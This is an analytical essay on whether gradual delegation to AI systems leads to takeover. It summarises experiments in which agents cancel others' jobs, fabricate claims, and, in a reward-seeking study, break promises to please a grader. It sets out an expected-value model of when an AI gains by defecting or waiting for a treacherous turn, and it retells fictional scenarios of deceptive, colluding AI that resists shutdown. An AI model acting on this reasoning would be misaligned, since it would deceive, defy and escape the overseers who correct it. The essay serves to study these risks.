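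Supervision keeps people in control only if they pay attention and know the work well enough to notice mistakes. Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi doubt that either condition will hold in a position paper from August 2026, which EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) summarises. They argue that people who repeatedly approve an AI agent's actions may start paying less attention, and they repeat the warning about lost skills that Mitchell gave CBS News. Armstrong and Shah are more hopeful, because pilots and power plant operators have supervised automated systems for decades and researchers know a fair amount about designing such jobs well.

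### Separate agents for separate people

Greenblatt and Krueger disagreed about whether people would stay in control if each of them had a loyal AI system. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested the much smaller question of how well people do when each has their own agent and they all need the same scarce resource. They built 77 simulated scenarios and compared teams of separate agents with a single agent that served everyone. In the main version, the separate agents could message each other.

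In one of the four settings, researchers shared a computing budget. In another, programmers had to get fixes into shared software before a deadline, and in a third, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic. The table shows the results for two Claude models.

| Setting and measure | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, one shared agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one shared agent |
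|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Software deadline: value of the fixes included, as a share of the best possible | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic: urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

In the fourth setting, a group shared a food order or a booking, and one person had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The shared agent honoured the request about twice as often as the separate agents.

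The teams failed in different ways:

- When teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything at all fell from 66% to 10%.
- Agents running on GPT and Qwen models often stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average. Opus 5 agents never did this. The runs with such interference usually had better overall results.
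- At the clinic, some patients' details arrived over several calls. Among the patients of this kind whom Opus 5 teams failed to book in time, some agent had all the relevant facts by the end in 80% of cases.
- In the group orders, the agent that placed the order had often not yet read the message with the special request. More than half of the Claude teams' runs also contained at least one claim about a person that the agent had no basis for.

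None of this harm required an agent to turn against its own user. But the agents misbehaved by making things up and cancelling other people's jobs, so these are not pure cases of harm by well-behaved AI.

Paliskara and colleagues could prevent many of these failures. At the clinic, they told every agent to insist on a same-day appointment, to act on what it heard from other callers, and to book before ending the call. Success rose to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5, in both cases higher than the shared agent's rate without those instructions. In the group orders, they repeated runs that had failed, but stopped the Opus 5 agents from ordering until they had read their messages. The agents honoured the request in 73.1% of these runs, compared with 45.5% in repeats without this change.

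These remedies need someone who can set rules for all the agents. A clinic can do that, but Paliskara and colleagues point out that groups of agents that form on their own may have nobody who can. The small states in Duvenaud's imagined arms race have no such authority either.

The results also suggest a difficulty for Drago and Laine, who want each person to have their own AI system so that power stays spread out. If a shared agent usually does better, people have a good reason to use it, and whoever controls it gains influence over all of them. Paliskara and colleagues didn't test whether people would choose the shared agent.

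Agents can also fail together because they think alike. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of nine agents saw the same record and then chose between resources to complete eight jobs. Groups running on a model called Sol completed 6.00 jobs on average. This rose to 7.25 when each agent's prompt contained a different number, and fell to 5.12 when all nine prompts contained the same number. Across all groups, the agents requested the most popular resource about equally often in both cases, so the different numbers probably helped by spreading requests more evenly within each group. Agents running on a Haiku model ignored the numbers and always chose the same resource.

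Christiano's correlated failure also depends on many systems making the same mistake at once. This experiment shows that they can do so without any agreement, but not that they would revolt together.

### When safety is nobody's job

The agents in *Worse Together* served people with competing requests. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave all the agents in a team the same goals, but the teams still often behaved less safely than a single agent. Each team had one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model.

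The agents' first task was to write software that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people. Treating only those 27 and discharging the rest would cost 27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500 = $144,500, or $1,445 per patient. The agents couldn't meet both goals and had to decide which mattered more.

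With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, software from teams of agents had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than software from a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and no more than about 5 points for two less capable models. A second task, recommending news articles, involved a tradeoff between views and misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17 points. So a developer can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent or from a team's results on another task.

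Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the gap in the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility, as when bystanders at an accident each expect someone else to help. The programmers looked after their own parts of the software. The teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole system on real data, to discover that it was missing sick patients, and to try to fix the problem once they had discovered it. These three differences accounted for 84% of the gap across the five models. The explanation is weaker for the news task, where it held consistently only for Opus 4.7.

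Every programmer in these teams did roughly what the manager asked. Developers usually want agents to stay within their assigned task, because an agent that exceeds its instructions can also be dangerous. The result resembles the imagined ministry, where nobody controls the outcome even though every machine obeys. It is probably the best experimental support so far for the idea that a group can do harm even if no member defects.

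The most effective remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with the power to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements. In most cases, the team then behaved nearly the same as a single agent. Neither having agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped.

A company can easily appoint a safety lead, but it is less clear who could appoint one for an economy. If the lead is an AI system, people also have to trust it with a lot of authority.

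Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and another Claude model judged from the transcripts whether the agents had tested the system and fixed problems. In a further experiment, agents wrote consulting proposals either alone or in teams. With Opus 4.1, an older model, the teams' proposals were clearly less ethical than a single agent's, but the gap was smaller for most of the newer models.

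### What training teaches a model to want

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually automated, scores the model's answers and training strengthens whatever scored well. A model might learn from this to do what its users and developers want, or it might learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards, which researchers call reward-seeking. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what people want.

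Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. The documents never described how a model had behaved, so the copies had no example to imitate.

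In the main honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to complete the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

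Whether the late version was honest depended mostly on what it thought the grader wanted, even when that went against the company's leadership. Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern in a test that tempted the model to falsify reports to a regulator. They also tested the model on harmless questions of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the model increasingly followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. When the grader was not one of the parties, the model's preferences changed comparatively little.

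A summary of the study on OpenAI's blog, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, includes an example that uses no invented documents. When a user asked a late version of the model for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt suggested that a grader would reward even numbers, the model answered 4.

The evidence is limited because it comes from a single training run of a model that newer ones have since overtaken, and mostly from short programming tasks. The versions studied also had not had the safety training that OpenAI gives models before releasing them. Training on the invented documents might have changed the models in other, unintended ways.

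Still, the study makes intermediate misalignment more believable. The late version of o3 was misaligned because it knowingly acted against what it believed its developers wanted, but this didn't require a desire for power. Davidson thought people would probably notice if AI systems cared only about their scores, but Højmark and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. Safety tests are also graded, so a reward-seeking model may do very well on them.

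Reward-seekers might also want much less than the AI systems in Davidson's scenario, which keep more than 99% of the value they create. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* names reward-seeking as the most notable candidate for an unintended motive that would be easy to satisfy. An AI system that could easily get what it wants from its developers would gain less by disempowering them. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes that developers deliberately steer flawed training towards a harmless kind of reward-seeking, since other misaligned motives would be much more dangerous.

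However, the method used on o3 can't distinguish a model that pursues high scores for their own sake from one that pursues them to avoid modification or gain influence later. The second kind of model would be power-seeking, and its good behaviour would be the first stage of Bostrom's treacherous turn. The results are therefore consistent with both Davidson's scenario and the standard takeover story. Some deployed agents have already acted against human oversight, so the absence of resistance in the gradual accounts is an assumption.

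### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, the heads of several AI companies argued in public about how much people should hand over to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that a cure for cancer would be "a terrible sales pitch" if people had to give up all control over the future in return. Later, on 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI.

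Three days after Wang's post, the news site Axios reported that such remarks were aimed at the idea that people should let superintelligent AI make some decisions for them. Axios's sources described this idea as widespread at Anthropic. According to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, an Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had repeatedly called for human control of AI and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

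Amodei replied on 26 November that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that autocrats have always promised faster and better decisions than democracy, and that the case against them "applies word for word against governance by AI". He also objected that the article confused governing with specific tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which AI systems will increasingly do by themselves.

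Critics of Anthropic's chief could point to his earlier statements. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that he spoke to The New York Times in February about "life-critical, safety-critical cases" and said that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In late 2024, he predicted that AI systems would lead people and give them orders.

Amodei's distinction is clear enough for a car and a parliament, but the gradual accounts are mostly about cases in between. Suppose a government lets AI assess applications for benefits, and later lets it draft the rules and decide appeals. Each is a specific task, and a minister could approve all three while sincerely opposing government by AI, but AI would then be running the benefits system. The gradual accounts don't depend on anyone proposing the deliberate handover of society that Wang, Altman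 and Amodei all reject.

Anthropic said in its filing to go public that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September, and that each version of Claude speeds up work on the next. Amodei wrote that Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously. He added that limits may be necessary, but didn't say where they should be.

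## Could AI systems act unopposed later, and do the accounts say so?

The accounts differ on the standards their AI systems use to rank options and on who could still stop those systems at the end. The table applies the three claims from the first section to each account.

| Account | What its AI systems want | Who could still stop them at the end | (a) No AI system chooses to resist | (b) No single event settles the outcome | (c) Defection never becomes able to succeed |
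|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano (2019) | High scores on simple measures and, in some cases, influence | Probably nobody | Fails in the second part | Fails in the second part | Fails |
| Christiano (2021) | Reports that look good | Nobody | Holds until the machines seize the data centres | Doubtful | Fails |
| Critch | More production, under objectives nobody understands | Governments, by fighting a civil war, and later nobody | Doubtful | Holds | Fails |
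| Kulveit and colleagues | Largely unspecified | Nobody, unless someone keeps an independent off switch | Holds | Holds | Probably fails |
| Kasirzadeh | Whatever their various users ask | No organised authority, but the systems need the same failing power grids as people | Holds if people launched the cyberattack | Doubtful | Plausible |
| Moon and Boudreaux | Unspecified | Perhaps nobody | Holds until the systems refuse to give power back | Doubtful | Fails |
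| Drago and Laine | Whatever their owners ask | The owners on paper, perhaps nobody in practice | Holds unless AI bureaucracies refuse to shut down | Holds for the drift at the top, fails for North Korea | Fails |
| Davidson | Goals of their own, on which they spend most of what they produce | The owners, if the systems give way | Holds while the owners agree | Holds | Probably fails |

Claim (a) holds for at least part of nearly every account. Claim (c) is plausible only in Kasirzadeh's account, where AI systems could hardly govern the ruined society that remains. So by the end of most of these accounts, AI systems could act against people and nobody could stop them.

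Few authors say that AI systems could later act unopposed. Christiano does, and Boudreaux comes close when he warns that the systems might not give power back. Kulveit and colleagues explain why a human revolt would fail, but they don't explain what would happen if AI systems revolted. Whether an AI system would use an opportunity to act unopposed depends on its goals and on how well obeying already serves them.

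### When defection pays

According to Carlsmith, an AI system that tries to gain control on purpose must compare plans, choose one for escaping human control, and be able to carry it out. It must also care about some result in the world over a period long enough to gain control and then use it. For example, a takeover won't help an assistant fetch coffee within five minutes if the assistant can't take over the world in that time.

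For a system that meets these conditions, Carlsmith lists five things that decide whether an attempt is worthwhile. They are how much the system values its best lawful option, how much it values being in control, how much it dislikes the things it would have to do on the way, how likely it is to succeed, and how bad failure would be for it. A simple version of the calculation needs only four quantities:

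- B is the value to the system of complying.
- T is the value of a successful defection.
- F is the value of a failed one, after which people might retrain the system or shut it down.
- p is the chance that defection succeeds.

Defection has an expected value of pT + (1 − p)F. This is greater than B when

p > (B − F) / (T − F).

Suppose that T is 100, B is 60 and F is 0, so the threshold is 60/100, or 0.6. Suppose also that people hand over more work each year for ten years, and that this raises p from 0.05 to 0.90 in equal yearly steps of 0.085. After six years p is 0.56, and after seven it is 0.645. Defection becomes the better option during the seventh year, even though the machines do the same work as the year before and nobody has passed a law or signed anything unusual.

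The numbers are invented, but they show which changes make the most difference:

| Case | Threshold | When p passes it |
|---|---|---|
| The original example | 0.60 | Seventh year |
| Complying is worth 98 | 0.98 | Never |
| Failure is worth −100 | 0.80 | Ninth year |
| The system dislikes the necessary acts, which takes 35 off both T and F | 0.95 | Never |
| People restrict the system, so that complying is worth only 30 | 0.30 | Third year |
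| People order the system to shut down, so that complying is worth 0 | 0 | At once |

When complying is worth 98, the system already gets nearly everything it could gain by force. Davidson's AI systems may be in this position, since their owners let them keep more than 99% of what they produce. Wei Dai's influence-seekers, which see no reason to disrupt the current arrangement, are another example. In these cases, people are safe from a revolt because they have already given up most of what it could take.

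A shutdown order has the opposite effect. If complying is as bad for the system as failing, it loses nothing by trying to defect, however small its chances. The campaigners who tell the town's AI adviser to hand over its files could therefore provoke a defection. This is another reason to oppose delegation early, while an attempt would still fail. It also suggests that developers should build systems that don't mind being shut down.

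B might also rise over the same ten years, from 60 to 95, if AI systems gain more of what they want as people delegate more to them. The threshold would then rise from 0.60 to 0.95 and stay above p throughout.

The calculation leaves out the option of waiting. At the end of the seventh year, an immediate attempt has an expected value of 64.5, compared with 90 for an attempt three years later. A system that can look ahead, and expects to be running with the same goals in ten years, would do best to obey for the whole decade and then defect. It could make that plan in the first year, which is what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn. A system that compares only its present options would begin to favour defection in the seventh year, with no earlier intention to discover. The systems in Christiano's 2021 story are more like the second kind.

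Companies now replace their models often, so a model that cares only about what it does itself has little reason to wait ten years. To have more reason to wait, it would have to care about something its successors would also pursue, or expect to influence how people train them.

### Systems that never make the comparison

Many AI systems would never make this calculation. A program that forecasts demand for electricity may have no plan at all, and a chatbot may be able to plan without its answers depending on any plan. One reader of Carlsmith's essay on "first critical tries" wrote that nobody worries that Apple's Siri will suddenly send everyone the wrong way. People 50 years ago, the reader suggested, might have thought that an AI assistant everyone relied on to find the grocery store could easily take control of the world. Another reader replied that Siri isn't capable of coordinating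 in that way. By the time AI systems are, people may know enough about how they work not to worry.

If every important system were of this kind, the chance of success could rise to 0.90 without any danger of a deliberate takeover. But companies want AI systems that can run a project for a week or a business for a year, and such systems have to plan and aim for results. Carlsmith considers the time horizon a weak point in the usual argument for AI takeover. Training a system to make money over the next year doesn't obviously give it goals for the next century.

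However, the horizon a system needs depends on how long a takeover would take, and delegation shortens that. A system that has to build its own factories and robots needs a horizon of years, but if people have already built the factories and put AI in charge of them, a few days might be enough. A goal with too short a horizon to be dangerous in the first year might therefore be dangerous by the tenth, even if the goal had not changed.

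### How delegation makes a takeover easier

According to Carlsmith, the standard argument for AI takeover relies heavily on the premise that some AI system will be able to take over very easily and in many different ways. Bostrom's example of a machine whose only task is to make at least one paperclip illustrates this reliance. The machine takes over the world so that it can check again and again that the paperclip exists. That makes sense only if the takeover puts the paperclip at almost no risk. If there were even a 1% chance that people would catch the machine and destroy its paperclip, it would do better to leave the world alone.

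The number of routes to control also matters because, with enough of them, an intelligent system can probably find one that its rules don't cover. Suppose a system has a firm rule against lying. The rule protects people if the system can gain control only by deceiving the engineers. But if the system also manages the engineers' off switch, it might, without breaking that rule, fail to mention that the switch has stopped working.

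Many people doubt the standard argument's weakest premise, that an AI system will become intelligent enough to take over so easily. In the gradual accounts, AI systems could reach the same position with a much smaller advance in intelligence, because people give them the factories, weapons and passwords they would otherwise have to win.

Raymond Douglas, one of Kulveit's co-authors, agreed in the LessWrong discussion of their paper that it doesn't develop the connection between gradual disempowerment and takeover. He said the subject interested him partly because he thought gradual disempowerment makes a takeover more likely, much as races between developers do, but more generally. He warned that his co-authors might not agree with everything he wrote.

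Douglas could still imagine serious disempowerment without a takeover, and expected granting rights to AI systems to be the most important step towards it. But his comment changes how the paper fits with other work on AI risk, because Kulveit and colleagues present gradual disempowerment as an alternative to an abrupt takeover, while Douglas also sees it as one way people could become vulnerable to one.

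Delegation also makes a takeover more valuable to an AI system. Carlsmith points out that someone might want a peaceful kingdom but have no use for one they could take only by destroying it with nuclear weapons. Similarly, an AI system that killed everyone today would soon lose its electricity, because people run the power stations and make the spare parts. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post that accompanied a well-known scenario, gives 2030 as the earliest date for a misaligned AI to move against people, when it would have automated enough of the economy to survive without them.

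### Willing delegation followed by a strike

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario AI 2027 in April 2025. It has two endings. In the "race" ending, people hand over control much as they do in the gradual accounts, but the AI systems they trust are working against them.

By September 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4 doing its research. Agent-4's goals are to continue that research and gain influence, and they don't include people's welfare. Some of OpenBrain's researchers find signs of this, and a memo about it reaches the newspapers. But a Chinese competitor is only two months behind, and a committee of company managers and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals instead of OpenBrain's.

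In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup in December 2027, but people could probably still shut it down. It therefore makes itself useful by giving excellent advice, following the rules almost all the time and becoming an adviser to most senior officials. The project describes that month as probably the last in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future.

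Most of what follows would fit the gradual accounts. In 2028, people lose their jobs but are happy to be replaced, because the government shares the proceeds generously. American and Chinese generals take people out of military decisions because each side fears the other's new weapons. Robots build factories that make more robots. In 2029, the two countries agree to replace their AI systems with a joint one, Consensus-1, which is supposed to help both flourish but actually serves a bargain between the two misaligned systems it replaces. People know they could not win a fight against the machines, but they grow more trusting with every peaceful week. Diseases and poverty are disappearing, and most people think somebody has solved alignment.

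Consensus-1 waits because each month of building makes it more certain to win. It releases a dozen biological weapons in mid-2030, about two and a half years after people's last good chance to stop it, and sends drones to kill the survivors.

In the race ending of AI 2027, people in 2029 would have seen roughly what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, with people growing richer while machines made the decisions. They could have concluded that claims (a) and (b) were true, but claim (a) had been false since 2027, when Agent-4 began to deceive its developers. According to the website's summary of this ending, the AI easily got itself deployed everywhere because people wanted to deploy it anyway.

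The gradual accounts are reassuring partly because many people might still object. The Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin suggested that everyone should have their own AI system that is explicitly loyal to them, which resembles Drago and Laine's proposal. In the discussion of *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo answered that in the race ending nobody ever learns how to make an AI system loyal to anyone. A small company might work it out in 2028, but that would be too late, and OpenBrain's AI systems might sabotage its work. Eli Lifland, another member of the AI 2027 project, thought it mattered more whether people in 2028 could tell an aligned system from a misaligned one.

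AI 2027 is a story, so it can't show that delegation usually ends like this. It does show that a long, peaceful handover can still include a decisive moment of defection. But its AI systems are far from perfect at hiding. Researchers catch Agent-4 while they could still switch it off, and people lose because six committee members are more afraid of China than of Agent-4.

### Systems that would have to act together

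Most of the gradual accounts involve thousands of separate AI systems, and no single one of them could take over. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Carlsmith distinguishes four ways in which AI systems could be in a position to disempower people:

- **Unilateral:** one AI agent could take over without help from any other.
- **Coordinated:** a group of agents could take over together, and they are able to make and carry out a common plan.
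- **Correlated over a short time:** people would lose control if enough agents sought power at about the same time, even without any contact between them.
- **Correlated over a long time:** the same would happen even if the agents acted months or years apart.

Carlsmith thinks people may well be able to prevent a unilateral takeover by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any one AI system. But they would probably rely on other AI systems to do this. If only an AI can defend a bank against an AI hacker, and only an AI can check the defender's work, a growing share of power passes through AI systems. Those systems may then be able to take over together, even if none of them could alone.

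People could still prevent a joint takeover by keeping the systems from communicating privately, though this is harder when the systems are very intelligent and deal with one another all day in ways people can't follow. Blocking private communication also doesn't prevent correlated failures, which a war or a first open rebellion could set off, much as Christiano described. When failures come months apart, people have time to repair the damage from one before the next.

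Needing partners usually makes defection less attractive. Suppose a takeover requires the systems of ten companies, and each would join with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. The chance that all ten join is 0.9^10, or about 35%, well below the 60% threshold in the earlier example. The winners would also have to share the prize, so T would be lower for each of them. But if all ten companies use copies of one model, the copies may well make the same choice, and the chance could be close to 90%. Relying on several very different models is therefore safer in this respect than having every company use the same one.

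AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) tells a story in which misaligned AI systems decide against a takeover. Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and allies itself with a misaligned Chinese model, later named Deep-2. The American government then orders Agent-4 to shut down, but copies of it survive abroad. The two allies gain control over weapons in several countries, but they estimate that a takeover would have a 10% chance of success against Elara-3, a largely aligned American model that will soon overtake them.

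Deep-2 and Agent-4 offer Elara-3 a deal. Elara-3 can do as it likes with Earth if the three of them divide the rest of the universe. Deep-2 gets 50%, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 gets 25% to look after for the United States and its allies. The American government accepts. Other governments and the public learn only about an arms control treaty.

The formula explains the two allies' choice. If they had won everything and divided it in the same proportion as in the deal, Deep-2 would have had two thirds and Agent-4 one third. The deal gives each of them three quarters of that share. If they value only their share, and failure would leave them with nothing, fighting would be better than the deal only if it had more than a 75% chance of success. Without the deal, they expected to become powerless as the United States pulled ahead. B would then have been close to zero, and even a 10% chance would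 have been worth taking.

AI systems may threaten people without ever attacking them, so a peaceful outcome doesn't prove that they were harmless. Humanity survives in this story, but loses three quarters of the universe to systems that had only a one-in-ten chance of taking it by force. The American government concedes so much because it and Elara-3 fear a war more than their opponents do.

### Kings, conquerors and Neanderthals

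Both sides of the argument cite history. In the debate about Davidson's notes, Kulveit used the British monarchy to show that a ruler can lose power while its outward forms remain. English kings have had customs collectors since about the 13th century. At first, the king had a lot of say in what they collected and could spend the money. Today, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs still collects taxes in the king's name, but he has no control over them.

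A commenter objected that British kings did not lose power peacefully. Charles I fought a civil war against Parliament, and the winners beheaded him in 1649. James II defied Parliament again and lost his throne in 1688 to a ruler who accepted limits on royal power. The American colonies broke away in a war, and French revolutionaries executed Louis XVI. After that, British monarchs gave up their remaining powers without a fight when Parliament asked. On this reading, the equivalent would be AI systems conquering a few countries by force and the others then surrendering.

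The commenter also described the influence of writers, which they thought had mattered less than the threat of revolution. Most of the best writers were commoners, and many argued for giving power to the people. Aristocrats read Voltaire because he was witty, and some were sincerely convinced. AI systems that write the most enjoyable books and films could persuade people in a similar way.

British history supports the objection better than it supports Kulveit's argument. The monarchs' later concessions were gradual and peaceful, but they came after Parliament had shown that it could win. Queen Anne was the last monarch to refuse consent to a bill, and she did so in 1708, only 20 years after James II fled. A long series of voluntary concessions can therefore follow a decisive moment as well as lead up to one. The comparison is imperfect because the AI systems in most gradual accounts make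 no demands, as Parliament openly did.

In another discussion, a commenter compared AI takeover to European colonial conquest. The conquest lasted several hundred years, but the most important defeats were quick, and the conquerors had better weapons and many local allies. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519, and the Aztec capital fell in 1521. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in a day in 1532. Robert Clive won control of Bengal for the East India Company in a one-day battle at Plassey in 1757.

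Of these examples, Plassey is the closest to the gradual accounts. The company had traded in India for more than a century, and Indian rulers had allowed it because the trade was profitable. Clive then made a secret agreement with Mir Jafar, a commander in the Bengali ruler's army, who kept his troops out of the battle. The ruler lost partly because he relied on forces that no longer served him, as people do in AI 2027.

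The disappearance of the Neanderthals is a better example of a loss without a decisive moment. One of Carlsmith's readers mentioned it to show that a takeover doesn't need a single violent event. Modern humans spread through Europe and Asia over thousands of years, and nobody has found evidence of a decisive battle. But researchers still disagree about how far modern humans caused the extinction. Also, unlike humans developing AI, Neanderthals could not design their competitors or choose their jobs.

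In Mexico and Bengal, conquerors used existing divisions and dependence to take control within a few years. These historical cases are evidence that a slow change can end quickly, but they are better evidence about conflicts between groups of people than about AI.

### The best case that the moment dissolves

There may be no decisive moment at which AI systems become able to win. Carlsmith notes that any attempt succeeds only with some probability, so each AI system in a series might have a slightly better chance than the last. In the earlier example, it would be arbitrary to call 60% a decisive advantage but not 59%.

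AI systems might also have no reason to fight at any point. One of Carlsmith's readers argued that an AI system with strange goals could ask for the right to be paid, sell its services and buy an enormous number of paperclips. A war would be expensive and might fail, and other AI systems would have reasons to oppose it. People already live among others who don't share their values, and most never try to take over the world. If wars broke out, each side would probably include both people and machines.

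Another reader thought that the essay on first critical tries misplaces the danger, because competition could take meaningful control away from people first, and any decisive advantage for AI systems would result from that. Someone replied by asking whether any person or group controls the world now. If not, the problem may be that people never gain control.

Together, these points make a fairly strong argument that AI systems would have little need to fight for power, because they would gain it through contracts, sales and votes. Their chances of winning a fight would improve, but so would their position without one, and by the time they could win easily, they would already have most of what they wanted. Even in hindsight, an observer could not identify a year in which the outcome changed.

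Even so, this argument defends claims (a) and (b) much better than claim (c), which requires a revolt's chance of success to stay low throughout. If that chance rose evenly from 5% to 90% over ten years, nobody could say exactly when a revolt became feasible, but a revolt at the end would still be very different from one at the start.

The argument also holds only if every powerful system can satisfy its goals with what it can get lawfully. A system whose goal is to make paperclips can buy steel, but one whose goal is that nobody can switch it off can achieve that lawfully only if people agree to give up that ability.

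A peaceful transfer of power would not necessarily be good for people. The reader who proposed that AI systems earn their living thought such a transfer would not be very bad, and that people should judge artificial minds as they judge one another. Someone else imagined AI systems that gain power lawfully, decide that people use too many resources, legally reduce people's rights and leave a small human population in something like a nature reserve.

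### The best case that people only postpone it

The opposing argument starts from the last column of the table. In most of the accounts, a general refusal by the machines would eventually succeed, whatever they want. So delegation only delays the problem in the standard takeover story, and people then face it with more machines in place and fewer people who understand them.

AI systems also have to remain trustworthy for as long as they could win, a period that only begins at the decisive defection moment. Carlsmith points out that getting the first dangerous system right isn't enough, because developers may then build a more powerful one. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance that a new version or a change in circumstances makes AI systems prefer to defect when nobody could stop them. If the yearly chances are independent, the chance of at least one such year in 50 is 1 − 0.99^50,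 or about 40%. A shock such as a war would probably raise the risk far above 1% in some years.

This doesn't mean that disaster is likely. Carlsmith gives the example of taking a sip from a bottle of water. If the water contained a deadly poison, the drinker could not learn from the mistake, but poison is so unlikely that nobody worries. AI systems might be similarly safe, either because their developers understand them well or because training doesn't produce goals that lead to defection. The risk might then be one in a million per year, or about one in 20,000 over 50 years.

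The case that the moment for resistance is only postponed is stronger on what AI systems would be able to do, because it follows from the delegation that the accounts describe. It can't establish what the systems would choose to do, which depends on goals and alternatives that most of the accounts leave vague. The case that the moment dissolves is strongest on that question.

### What to look for in current models

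The two cases give different reasons to study today's AI systems. If power passes gradually and no system is waiting for an opportunity, problems should appear on a small scale first, and researchers can learn from ordinary mistakes as engineers do with other technologies. In *Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, the AI researcher Sam Marks similarly criticises Yudkowsky's talk of a "first critical try", which he thinks "downplays the importance of trial-and-error with non-critical tries". With a gradual shift, the most useful evidence would come as much from whole organisations as from individual models, through warning signs like those Boudreaux suggests.

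If AI systems could act unopposed only later, their good behaviour today is much weaker evidence of how they would behave then. Suppose a current model would have a 5% chance of succeeding if it defected, and that T is 100 and F is 0, as before. It will obey as long as obeying is worth more than 5 to it. Its obedience therefore rules out a threshold below 0.05, but the threshold could still be 0.06, 0.60 or 0.98. A million obedient conversations wouldn't narrow this range if the model's chance of success was equally small in all of them.

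Bad behaviour is more informative than good behaviour. A model that resists people when it has almost no chance of winning must have a very low threshold for resisting, misjudge its chances, or act out of habit without weighing them. Each of these is useful to know before people give the model more responsibility. But training away such failures could teach a model to wait for a better chance, as Christiano warned.

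Researchers can try to convince a model that its chance of success is better than it is. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's safety team tells a model that the employee who monitors it is on sick leave, or that an activist wants to free it and move it to an unmonitored computer. By then, the models are intelligent enough to suspect a test. Such tests are more useful if researchers can also examine the model's internals to check whether it believes the story.

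Other experiments could test the conditions for defection separately: how far ahead a model plans, whether it still avoids lying when a lie would help it a great deal, and how it reacts to learning that a different model will replace it. For example, a model that cares only about the current task could be safe in a position where a more far-sighted one would not be.

An AI system's chance of resisting successfully depends on more than the model, and people can measure part of it directly. Carlsmith expects the near-term case for trusting many AI systems to rest on what they are unable to do. An electricity company could switch off its AI systems for a weekend and see whether its engineers can keep the power on. If they can't, a refusal by the AI systems would already have a good chance of succeeding there, however well those systems have behaved.
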